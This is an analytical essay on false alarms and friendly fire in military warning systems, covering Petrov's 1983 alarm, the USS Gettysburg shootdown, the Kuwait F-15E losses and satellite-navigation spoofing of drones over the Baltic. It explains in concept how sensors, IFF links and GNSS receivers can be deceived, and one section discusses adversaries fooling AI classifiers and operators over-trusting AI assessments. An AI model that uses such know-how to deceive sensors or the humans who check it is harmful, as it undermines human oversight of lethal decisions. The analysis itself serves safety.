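Petrov later told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system raised an alarm, and that the strength and clarity of this alert made him suspicious (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*). If all the checks examined the same satellite's signal, a bright enough reflection could pass every one. Another group of operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles, but the rules gave precedence to the computer. He also believed the United States would start a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. Petrov reported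 a malfunction. According to a note to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), he decided in less than five minutes, largely by guessing.

Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that Petrov cited the ground radars, which showed no attack. They could hardly have helped him within five minutes, because radar that detects a missile 15 minutes before impact shows nothing for the first 15 minutes of a 30-minute flight, even in a real attack. Petrov's strongest evidence was his expectation about how a war would start, and it would have misled him if the United States had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders or radars.

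Petrov was right, but he probably did not decide alone whether there would be a war. The alarm had gone automatically to the general staff, and at least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to act. Soviet plans at the time also called for launching nuclear weapons only after others had exploded on Soviet territory. From 1984 the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite over the Atlantic to see the American missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of which would always be free of reflections.

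### Why warning centres want two kinds of sensor

American warning centres use two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, a principle called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars track the solid object. Sunlit clouds can mislead a satellite, but they do not return the radar echo of a missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack, but the moon has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect. Because the two sensors have different causes of error, agreement between them is much stronger evidence of an attack than longer observation by either one.

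Satellite warnings in particular need independent confirmation, because operators must make the satellites sensitive enough never to miss a launch. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and adjustments between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America.

Waiting for the radar uses up about half of the warning time. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive study, gives 25 to 30 minutes of warning for the satellites and about 15 for the main radars facing the Soviet Union. If commanders wait for the radar and then need six minutes to assess the warning, as in 1979, about nine minutes remain. The study quotes Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, who put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. That leaves two to six minutes to send the orders and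 launch the missiles, although officers could do some of the assessment while they wait.

Submarine-launched missiles allow less time than this, because the radars that the United States built in the 1960s to detect them gave only three to seven minutes' warning. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast gave a high-confidence warning that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, was on the conference call and later described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom, 1979). The duty officer decided not to bring in the defence secretary, because no other radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a spent rocket falling out of orbit. Letting the impact time pass was an effective check, but the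 risk was acceptable only because the predicted target was open ocean.

Russia had even less time. According to Forden and colleagues, American submarine missiles fired from the Atlantic in 1995 could have destroyed Moscow within 10 minutes of radar first detecting them, and missiles from the Pacific could have arrived with no warning at all. Shorter flight times push a government towards acting on the first sensor alarm. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that American safeguards had already weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching while an attack was under way. A government that can absorb a strike and retaliate afterwards does not have to act on an unconfirmed warning, and this was the Soviet approach.

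SAC's practice in 1980 is a more limited way to save time. Its bomber crews started their engines on weak evidence, a step they could reverse, while any use of nuclear weapons required several further decisions. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent. But if the other side sees bombers preparing to take off, it may raise its own alert. Journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether that could start a chain reaction, and an official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

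### Could an opponent deceive both?

To deceive both a heat sensor and a radar from outside, an opponent would in practice need a rocket, because the decoy would have to burn and fly like a missile. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a research rocket that unintentionally resembled one. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and its stages burned out and separated at heights and speeds much like those of an American Trident missile. It was flying away from Russia, but a nuclear explosion along its path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

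The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Russian satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields, which probably persuaded the leadership that no large attack had begun. Officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. A satellite watching the Norwegian coast might have made matters worse by correctly confirming that a rocket had taken off. Two sensors can establish that a rocket exists, but not what it carries or why someone launched it. In March 1980, the United States had called a Threat Assessment Conference after the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise and one at first appeared to be heading for America.

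Imitating a mass attack in this way would take hundreds of rockets. It would be cheaper for an intruder to insert false data where the computers combine the sensors' reports, which is where the faults of 1979 and 1980 occurred. The command posts recognized those alarms as false because the satellites and some radars also sent them data directly, without going through NORAD's computers. Data from the radars that watched for land-based missiles went only to NORAD, so when SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its officers could check the satellite data but not the data from those radars. An intruder would have had to falsify the direct satellite data as well as the data in NORAD's computers.

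An attacker could use false warnings to hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility when they asked whether the officers of June 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed "stray and erroneous data". Hiding an attack is a better reason to create false warnings than provoking a strike, because it is hard to see why a nuclear power would want to provoke a strike against itself, though a third country might want to provoke one between two others.

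A strict requirement that two sensors agree would also help such an attacker, who could keep the defenders in doubt by disabling only one. If the radars went blank after a satellite alarm, commanders would have to decide whether the cause was a fault or the start of an attack. If they treated the blank radars as confirmation, they would again face the danger of acting on a single sensor.

### AI in nuclear warning

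Government statements about AI and nuclear weapons have mostly concerned the decision to launch. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that AI should not decide how or when anyone uses a nuclear weapon, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Podvig considers such promises incomplete because the people who decide rely on information that computers have already processed. An AI system that only describes the situation can therefore still influence the decision.

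The main argument for using AI in warning systems is better detection. Peck reported that in 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to identify space and missile threats. Warning satellites already compare each heat source with stored examples of Soviet missiles, and a learned model might separate missiles from reflections more accurately than fixed rules. It would have plenty of harmless examples to learn from, since by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of satellite records of natural phenomena. A model that had learned how clouds reflect the sun near an equinox might have rejected the 1983 alarm at once. Faster sorting would also save some of the minutes commanders lose waiting for radar.

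An AI model that classified warning data would have no real mass attack to learn from, so its developers would have to train it on simulated ones. NORAD's screens showed simulated data in November 1979, and a model trained on similar scenarios might have rated that alarm as highly convincing. An opponent who learned how the model classified its inputs could also design false data to deceive it. Adding AI to the part of the system that combines data from all the sensors would carry the greatest risk, since a single deception there could distort the overall assessment.

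Podvig worries more about the people reading the screen. In June 1980 they gave a lot of weight to random numbers even though the sensors showed nothing. He asks what would have happened if a sophisticated AI system had given them an assessment instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. The crude display of 1980 made its errors easy to notice because it showed different numbers of missiles at different command posts. A model built to produce a coherent account might have removed those contradictions.

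In September 2026, critics told a Washington hearing that AI-assisted targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The same objection applies to warning systems. If AI saves five minutes, commanders can use the time to wait for radar data, or they can decide five minutes sooner. Podvig thinks the choice of technology matters less than the design of the network and the assumptions behind its procedures. Officers who expect an attack at any minute will tend to read an ambiguous warning as the start of one, whether it came from a simple counter or an AI model.

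## Friendly aircraft shot down over the Red Sea, Kuwait and Hormuz, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and December 2026, the United States lost five fighters to mistaken attacks by its own or allied forces: one over the Red Sea, three over Kuwait and one near the Strait of Hormuz. All nine people on board survived. There is no public evidence that enemy spoofing caused any of these losses, and officials have treated them all as mistakes. In each case, drones and missiles from Iran or Yemen's Houthi movement were in the air or had been shortly before. The crews that fired knew they were under attack and had to judge which objects were part of it, whereas the officers who watched for a nuclear strike had to judge whether an attack had begun at all.

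### A cruiser with unreliable links

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, it fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. One jet was shot down and the other narrowly escaped. The US Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later, and most of what follows comes from press accounts of it.

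Gettysburg had more ways to recognise a friendly aircraft than the isolated Patriot battery that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003. Besides IFF, it had Link 16, a data link on which each aircraft broadcasts its own position and identity, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that shares radar measurements between ships and aircraft. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft was also monitoring the area.

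Most of these systems were faulty that night. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before, and five more in the last five hours that nobody reported to the carrier. (Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, misdates the investigation's release but draws on its text in detail.) TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the symptoms: old IFF data stayed on the screen, encrypted replies did not appear, and the system failed to match IFF data with tracks from the cooperative network. Link 16 had also been dropping out for weeks.

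The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had little experience working with the carrier group it was protecting. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship took no part in planning that night's air strike on Yemen. Its crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones in which ships and fighters could both shoot. An officer on the carrier controlled those fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the missiles.

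### From the first track to the cease-fire that did not come

The times below are in UTC, three hours behind local time. They combine Shukla's chronology with the account in Marine Corps Times.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off for Yemen |
| 18:21 | The Hawkeye reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
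| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; the Hawkeye tracks eight more threats |
| Shortly after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last of the strike aircraft is back on the carrier |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging the first |
| 23:25–23:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles, about 40 seconds apart |
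| 23:25 | A staff lawyer notices friendly markings on the supposed missile; a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 23:30 | The carrier group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

Shukla puts the first launch at 23:24, a minute earlier than Marine Corps Times does. By either account, the crew fired within about two minutes of detecting the jets.

The Houthis had responded to the strike sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, so commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. After the strike aircraft landed, two fighter patrols, their refuelling aircraft and the Hawkeye were still flying, but people on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

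Several problems then coincided. A new team was taking over in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat. TWZ reports that the people on duty when the ship fired did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The Hawkeye's radar developed a fault. One of Gettysburg's own helicopters was coming in to land, and the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired.

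The reduced coverage may explain why the jets appeared so late. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect an aircraft at 2,000 feet from about 120 km, by the horizon formula given earlier. The first jet, flying at 300 knots, would take 13 minutes to cover that distance. A sea-skimming missile comes into view only a minute or two before it hits. A jet that emerges from a gap in radar coverage therefore seems to arrive as suddenly as a missile.

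The gap may also have erased a correct identification. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the Aegis combat system, writes that an operator received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the first jet before the ship reduced its coverage. He says that when the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its findings and does not name his sources, so his account is less certain than the timeline.

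The first jet's crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second jet was five nautical miles behind the first, or one minute at 300 knots. Its pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

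The carrier group used "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This resembles automatic mode, with an officer in place of the computer. Investigators thought the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. To do so, the admiral would have had to recognise the error, reach the right radio circuit and be believed within the 40 seconds between launches. People did shout warnings over the radio, but TWZ reports that others ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

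### Neither reasonable nor prudent

Investigators found Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", judging it against all the information available to him, including information he had failed to absorb. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report mentions several pieces of data that should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Investigators also found that people across the carrier group had enough time and information to prevent the shots, and that Hodges could have understood and allowed for the faults in his equipment and the weaknesses of his crew.

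A calculation with invented numbers shows why the equipment faults mattered so much. Suppose a new track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and a working IFF set fails to get a reply from one friendly aircraft in 100. A missile never replies, so silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If Link 16 is equally reliable and also shows nothing, the odds reach 10,000:1. But if each system misses half of all friendly aircraft, each silence only doubles the odds. They then reach 4:1, which is too low for a crew that requires 5:1 before firing. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that does not know its equipment is failing will read 4:1 as near certainty.

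The jets' height and speed were further signs that they were not missiles. The jets were at 2,000 and 5,000 feet, while anti-ship cruise missiles usually finish their flight a few metres above the waves and at roughly twice the first jet's speed. Because of redactions, it is unclear what height and speed the crew saw, or whether anyone compared them with those of a missile.

Eyer thinks the Navy tends to settle such cases by blaming one captain. He writes that the ship received its command software with undisclosed faults that sometimes delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions. He says one operator identified the jet from its emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Navy officials later confirmed part of this account, telling TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet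 and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis.

These faults help explain the crew's confusion but only partly excuse the decision. Anyone reading the ship's log could see that IFF was failing eleven times a day, even without knowing about the software. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and for not voicing doubts. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and an inexperienced group.

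### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

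"Air defences" in the statement could mean missile batteries on the ground or fighters in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, but its three sources were familiar only with initial reports of the incident.

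TWZ (2026) could not confirm the Journal's account but found it plausible. Video showed one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. That damage, and the survival of all six people, would fit small missiles fired from behind. If they were heat-seeking, the Americans might have had no warning, because such missiles do not need to emit a radar signal. The pilots might also have dismissed radar signals from Kuwaiti fighters, which were nearby hunting drones. This is informed guesswork from a few seconds of film, and TWZ does not rule out a missile fired from the ground.

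Why the shooter did not recognise the F-15Es is also unknown. New Lines Magazine asks whether all three jets failed to answer IFF or the fault was on the receiving side. Three independent transponder failures are very unlikely. If each transponder failed on one flight in 100, all three would fail on only one in a million flights together. A shared cause is far more plausible. The jets could have carried the same wrong codes, the shooter's equipment could have been faulty, or the shooter may never have sent an IFF query. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the first misidentification probably made the next two seem right.

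No inquiry findings appear to be public. Air Data News reported that neither Central Command nor Kuwait's defence ministry had confirmed the aircraft or weapon involved. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that figures from the US Congressional Research Service list all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. These figures agree with the official account but do not establish who fired or why.

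### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected off the coast of Oman and was soon rescued. Two days later, Central Command gave the preliminary cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It also said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had earlier launched several drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces in the area.

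Little else is established. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. In its statement, Central Command did not identify the other aircraft or its weapon, or give a reason for the mistake. A full investigation is under way. On the day of the statement, the Pentagon announced that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in its official vocabulary, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026). The phrase is therefore the new general label for such incidents and does not indicate whether a sensor, a data link or a person was at fault.

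### What an opponent could exploit

A crew under real attack fires on less evidence, and to some extent it should. The ship in the earlier worked example needed eight hostile readings to justify a shot because hostile objects were rare. If one object in three is hostile, three readings are enough. The Truman group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones that night, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, so its crews had good reason to expect more. But a crew that believes no friendly aircraft are flying no longer puts the odds at one in three, because it takes every new track to be hostile before examining it.

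Orders can lower the threshold for firing further. Eyer says ships under attack in these conditions must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. That is sensible against a missile, which sends no identifying signal, but it makes a friendly aircraft's survival depend on a working radio exchange.

An opponent could exploit this without creating any false targets, by sending a few cheap drones at intervals to keep the defending fighters in the air. Those fighters eventually have to return through the same airspace as the drones. The jets Gettysburg fired at were returning from this kind of defence, an hour and a half after the last strike aircraft had landed. The Houthis created this situation just by continuing to attack, and nothing suggests that they planned it.

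Jamming would make this problem worse. In the 1988 Green Flag exercise, simulated jamming made Patriot crews far more likely to "fire" on stray friendly fighters. Brief, irregular interference could be more dangerous than total jamming, because a crew that has lost every link at least knows that silence means little. Brief interference would look like the routine faults that Gettysburg's crew had stopped reporting, so a crew would keep trusting the system between interruptions.

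Losing links also removes independent channels that might have exposed the error. IFF, Link 16 and the detection of radar emissions use different signals, but if Eyer is right, messages from all three got stuck in the same program on Gettysburg, so the channels were less independent than they seemed. An intruder who could delay messages in that program would not need to interfere with any of the signals.

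Firing on a friendly aircraft benefits the opponent even if the missile misses. Shukla reports that after the shootdown, the carrier group flew much less and tightened its firing procedures. Fewer patrols and slower firing would both have helped the Houthis.

### Would more automation have prevented the losses?

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg's recently upgraded Aegis system as one of the most modern in service. According to Eyer, the system also had an automatic safeguard against shooting down friendly aircraft, which sends an IFF query before every missile launch and blocks the launch if a valid encrypted reply comes back. If no reply arrives, the system allows the launch, so a fault in IFF disables the safeguard.

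Engineers could reverse that rule and block every shot unless IFF has recently passed a self-test. This would have protected the F/A-18s, but if each of the eleven daily failures lasted ten minutes, the ship would be unable to fire for almost two hours a day, and an attacker could lengthen that by jamming. A milder rule would let the crew fire during a fault only after a warning on the captain's screen and a spoken check with the carrier. If the carrier answered in 15 seconds, the check would have used a small part of the time between detection and launch, but it would use nearly all of that time against a supersonic missile first detected 20 seconds away.

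This incident supports the case for automation that checks and reminds. The facts that would have saved the jet were scattered among people on two ships, and computers are well suited to gathering them. Software could have passed a warning about IFF to the next watch, kept a count of aircraft still flying, and compared the new tracks with the carrier's landing pattern. But it would have needed the same messages that the ship's existing program was delaying. If recordings from that night survive, the Navy could replay them through the corrected system to test how much the repairs help.

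The Gettysburg evidence counts against the separate proposal to fire automatically. The crew took one or two minutes between detection and launch. In automatic mode, the system could have fired within seconds of classifying the tracks as missiles, using the same faulty data. A person could in theory have stopped it, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first warning. Automatic mode might also have put the third F/A-18 at greater risk, since the crew tracked it but held fire.

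Fully automatic firing would still be quicker against a real missile, and a crew facing a dozen missiles at once might have no other choice. But Gettysburg faced two tracks that night, and according to Shukla's chronology, no warship had fired for more than two hours beforehand.

The Kuwait incident is weaker evidence about the risks of automated air defence than it first appeared. New Lines Magazine used it to warn about AI in air defence when it was still possible that a Patriot battery had fired. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired, as press reports suggest, the mistake was human, and an automatic block on shots at aircraft that answer IFF might have prevented it. The block would have worked only if the F-15Es were answering, and neither government has said whether they were.

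## Satellite-navigation spoofing and stray drones over the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones bound for ports and refineries in north-western Russia repeatedly flew into Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Finland, and NATO fighters shot down at least three of them. Several governments have recorded Russian interference with satellite navigation over the Baltic, but Russia denies interfering. The governments disagree about whether Russia steers the drones towards its neighbours or only drives them away from targets in Russia.

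The interference affected the drones' receivers, not the defenders' radars. A Latvian radar that showed a drone crossing the border was correct, but it could not show who had launched the drone or whether Latvia was the target.

### How a receiver can be right about the sums and wrong about the place

Satellite navigation systems include the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, so a signal that took 70 milliseconds has travelled about 21,000 km. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth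 satellite. For each satellite i it has the equation

ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b,

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns.

Satellite-navigation signals are extremely faint when they arrive, and a receiver can detect them only by matching them against a known pattern. A jammer on the ground can easily drown them in noise, and the receiver then reports no position. A spoofer sends the same pattern with false timing. It can copy ordinary civil signals exactly because their patterns are public. If the counterfeit is stronger than the real signal, the receiver may follow it, solve the position equations correctly and report a false position with no sign of error.

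Delaying every signal equally changes the clock error, b, but not the computed position. To move the position, the spoofer has to change the delays relative to one another. A single transmitter gives every receiver in range the same false position, because travel to a receiver delays all the counterfeit signals equally and so changes only b.

Spoofing can send a drone into Latvia even if nobody chose Latvia as its destination. Suppose a drone is flying north through Russia, 30 km from the Latvian border, and false signals place it 40 km east of its planned route. Its autopilot turns west to get back. If the false position stays fixed, the drone still appears to be too far east, so it keeps heading west, across the border, until it leaves the transmitter's range.

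### From the first crashes to the November alerts

Ukraine was attacking Russia's Baltic ports, which handle nearly 40% of the country's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). On 23 March a drone crashed in southern Lithuania during a raid on the oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later one hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia, and another fell in eastern Latvia. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) thought Russian electronic warfare had probably caused these incidents. Four more drones, all carrying explosives, came down in Finland in March and April.

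On 7 May three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. One flew out again and two crashed. Emergency crews found damage to four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). NATO jets patrolled the border for several hours without firing. The ministry says radars detected the drones as they entered, but the commander of the armed forces, quoted in Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026), said that detection technology had failed. Both statements could be true if the radars lost the drones farther inland. The prime minister complained that residents had not been warned in time. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that the defence minister left office on 10 May and the prime minister resigned three days later.

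On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over southern Estonia. NATO told Reuters that its Baltic air patrols had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance. The next day, a drone approaching Vilnius closed the city's airport and sent Lithuanian members of parliament into shelters. It was the city's first such alert since 2022, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). Latvia called on NATO jets again on 21 May.

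UNITED24 Media's *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace* (2026) reports that a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June and another NATO fighter shot down another on 14 August. Six days later, in *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026), the Latvian defence ministry identified the August drone as a Ukrainian one that had arrived from Belarus.

Attempts to shoot down drones were less successful in the autumn. During a Ukrainian raid on the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and people in parts of all three states were warned to take shelter. One alert covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). According to Euronews' *'A restless and difficult night' in the Baltics* (2026), NATO jets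 twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, and observers reported dozens of suspected weather balloons the same night.

On 27 November, Latvia sent up jets and an interceptor drone after an intruder briefly crossed its border. The interceptor returned to its launch site. Cole (2026) writes in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the military did not say where the intruder had come from or whether it was destroyed. Estonia scrambled jets the same morning.

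### Steering, jamming or drift

Ukraine says Russia steered the stray drones into Finland and the Baltic states. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, cited intelligence in March and said that "in all these cases these were deliberate and targeted actions by Russia" (Euromaidan Press, *Kyiv accuses Russia of redirecting drones into Finland and Baltics*, 2026). Ukraine has also apologised to Finland and Estonia. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, made the same accusation in May, while an adviser to Lithuania's president said only that Russian steering was possible.

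Russia denies interfering with navigation. On the day of the Rēzekne strike, its defence ministry instead accused Ukraine of launching attacks on St Petersburg from Latvian airspace, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Russia's ambassador to the United Nations later said that Ukraine planned to launch drones from inside Latvia and other Baltic states. Latvia's envoy called this "pure fiction", and Meduza found no independent confirmation that the Baltic states had opened their airspace.

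There is good evidence that someone is interfering with satellite navigation on a large scale. Lithuania's communications regulator counted 36 Russian spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. It put their range at 450 km, but the official who gave these figures did not explain how the regulator had measured it (Reuters, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, 2026). The Finnish communications agency, Traficom, recorded satellite-navigation interference around the clock in spring 2026, mainly in aviation (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, 2026). Estonia's armed forces reported both spoofing and jamming on 19 May.

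For low-flying drones near Latvia's border with Russia, a transmitter in mainland Russia is a likelier source of interference than one in Kaliningrad. An Estonian engineer cited by Via Baltica says Russia has a large network of jammers just across the border. The 450 km figure does not establish that Kaliningrad's antennas can reach the drones. Signals at satellite-navigation frequencies travel mostly in straight lines, so the horizon formula used earlier for radars applies here too. An antenna 100 metres up has a line of sight of 450 km only to a receiver almost 10 km high, about where airliners cruise. For a drone at 500 metres the limit is about 133 km, and the Latvian-Russian border is more than 350 km from Kaliningrad. Unusual weather can carry signals beyond the horizon, and a transmitter on an aircraft would have a much longer line of sight.

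This weakens a Daily Telegraph report that a powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad was directing drones at the Baltic states and Finland. A BBC analysis, carried in BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), notes that the newspaper did not provide a full set of signal recordings, flight paths, intelligence or debris analysis. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security expert who had seen some of the fallen drones, doubted the theory because several had come down in random places. He thought Russia was mainly jamming, since controlling a drone is harder and there is little time to do it.

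Finland has published the most specific finding. After an investigation of about five months, its police and border guards concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the four drones off course. In their statement, quoted in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026), they do not allege that anyone steered the drones. Once a drone has lost its satellite fix, a crosswind of 10 metres per second pushes it 36 km sideways in an hour if its course is not corrected, and a heading error of three degrees puts it 16 km off its line after 300 km.

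Those errors are large enough to explain many of the incidents if the planned routes run close to the border. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters the routes do run close to it, and that Ukraine uses NATO territory as a kind of shield because Russia is reluctant to fire towards it. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said Ukraine chooses routes to minimise the threat to its allies.

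The list of incidents is also a biased sample. A drone that drifts west into Latvia makes the news, but one that drifts east and crashes in a Russian forest may go unreported. The known crashes may therefore overstate how often drones drift west. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out that only a small number of the hundreds of drones sent towards north-western Russia have strayed into NATO countries. If Russia had a reliable way to steer drones into those countries, more should have ended up there, unless Russia used it sparingly.

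Two drones apparently hit the same point on an oil depot in Rēzekne. This seems to be the best evidence for steering, but target-recognition software could also explain it. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' drone centre, suggested this explanation because long-range drones can carry software that searches for the kind of target they are meant to hit, and the Latvian oil tanks resembled Russian ones. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) presents this as an unconfirmed possibility. If it is right, the interference only had to bring the drones into the area, and their recognition software then guided them to the depot.

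The peaks in interference during Ukrainian raids fit either explanation, since Russia would also switch on its transmitters then if it wanted only to protect its ports. MTV Uutiset reported that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, thought it implausible that Russia was deliberately steering drones towards Finland, because it was too busy defending itself. This is a judgement about Russia's motive, though as president he has access to military intelligence.

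Public evidence indicates that Russian interference probably caused many of the incursions, but does not prove that Russia steered the drones deliberately. Flight recordings from a recovered drone could help distinguish jamming, which should appear as a loss of position, from crude spoofing, which should appear as a sudden jump that the drone's speed cannot explain. A clear jump would show that Russia had sent false positions, but not that it wanted the drone to land in Latvia. The intelligence Ukraine cites may contain better evidence, but Ukraine has not published it.

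### Seventeen minutes to Rēzekne

Rēzekne is nearly 50 km from the Russian border. At 50 metres per second, a plausible speed for a long-range propeller drone, an intruder covers that distance in about 17 minutes. A fighter that starts 250 km away and flies at 250 metres per second also needs about 17 minutes after take-off to arrive, and its pilot must then find a small, low-flying target. Seventeen minutes is much longer than the seconds available to a warship, but the fighter's flight can use all of it.

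On arrival, the pilot may still be unable to fire. The Latvian ministry says NATO's patrols may engage only after identifying the target by eye, and only when certain that the shot will not endanger civilians. Those rules protect airliners and people on the ground, but they also let some drones through. On 7 May the result was damage to four empty tanks. A missed drone could injure people if it hit a block of flats, as a Russian drone did in the Romanian city of Galați on 29 May, injuring two.

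A drone's appearance may not reveal whose it is. Kohv told the BBC that most of the fallen drones examined in the region were of the Shahed type, a shape that Russia also uses. IFF does not help either, because replying to coded radio signals would make a drone on its way to attack Russia easier for Russia to find.

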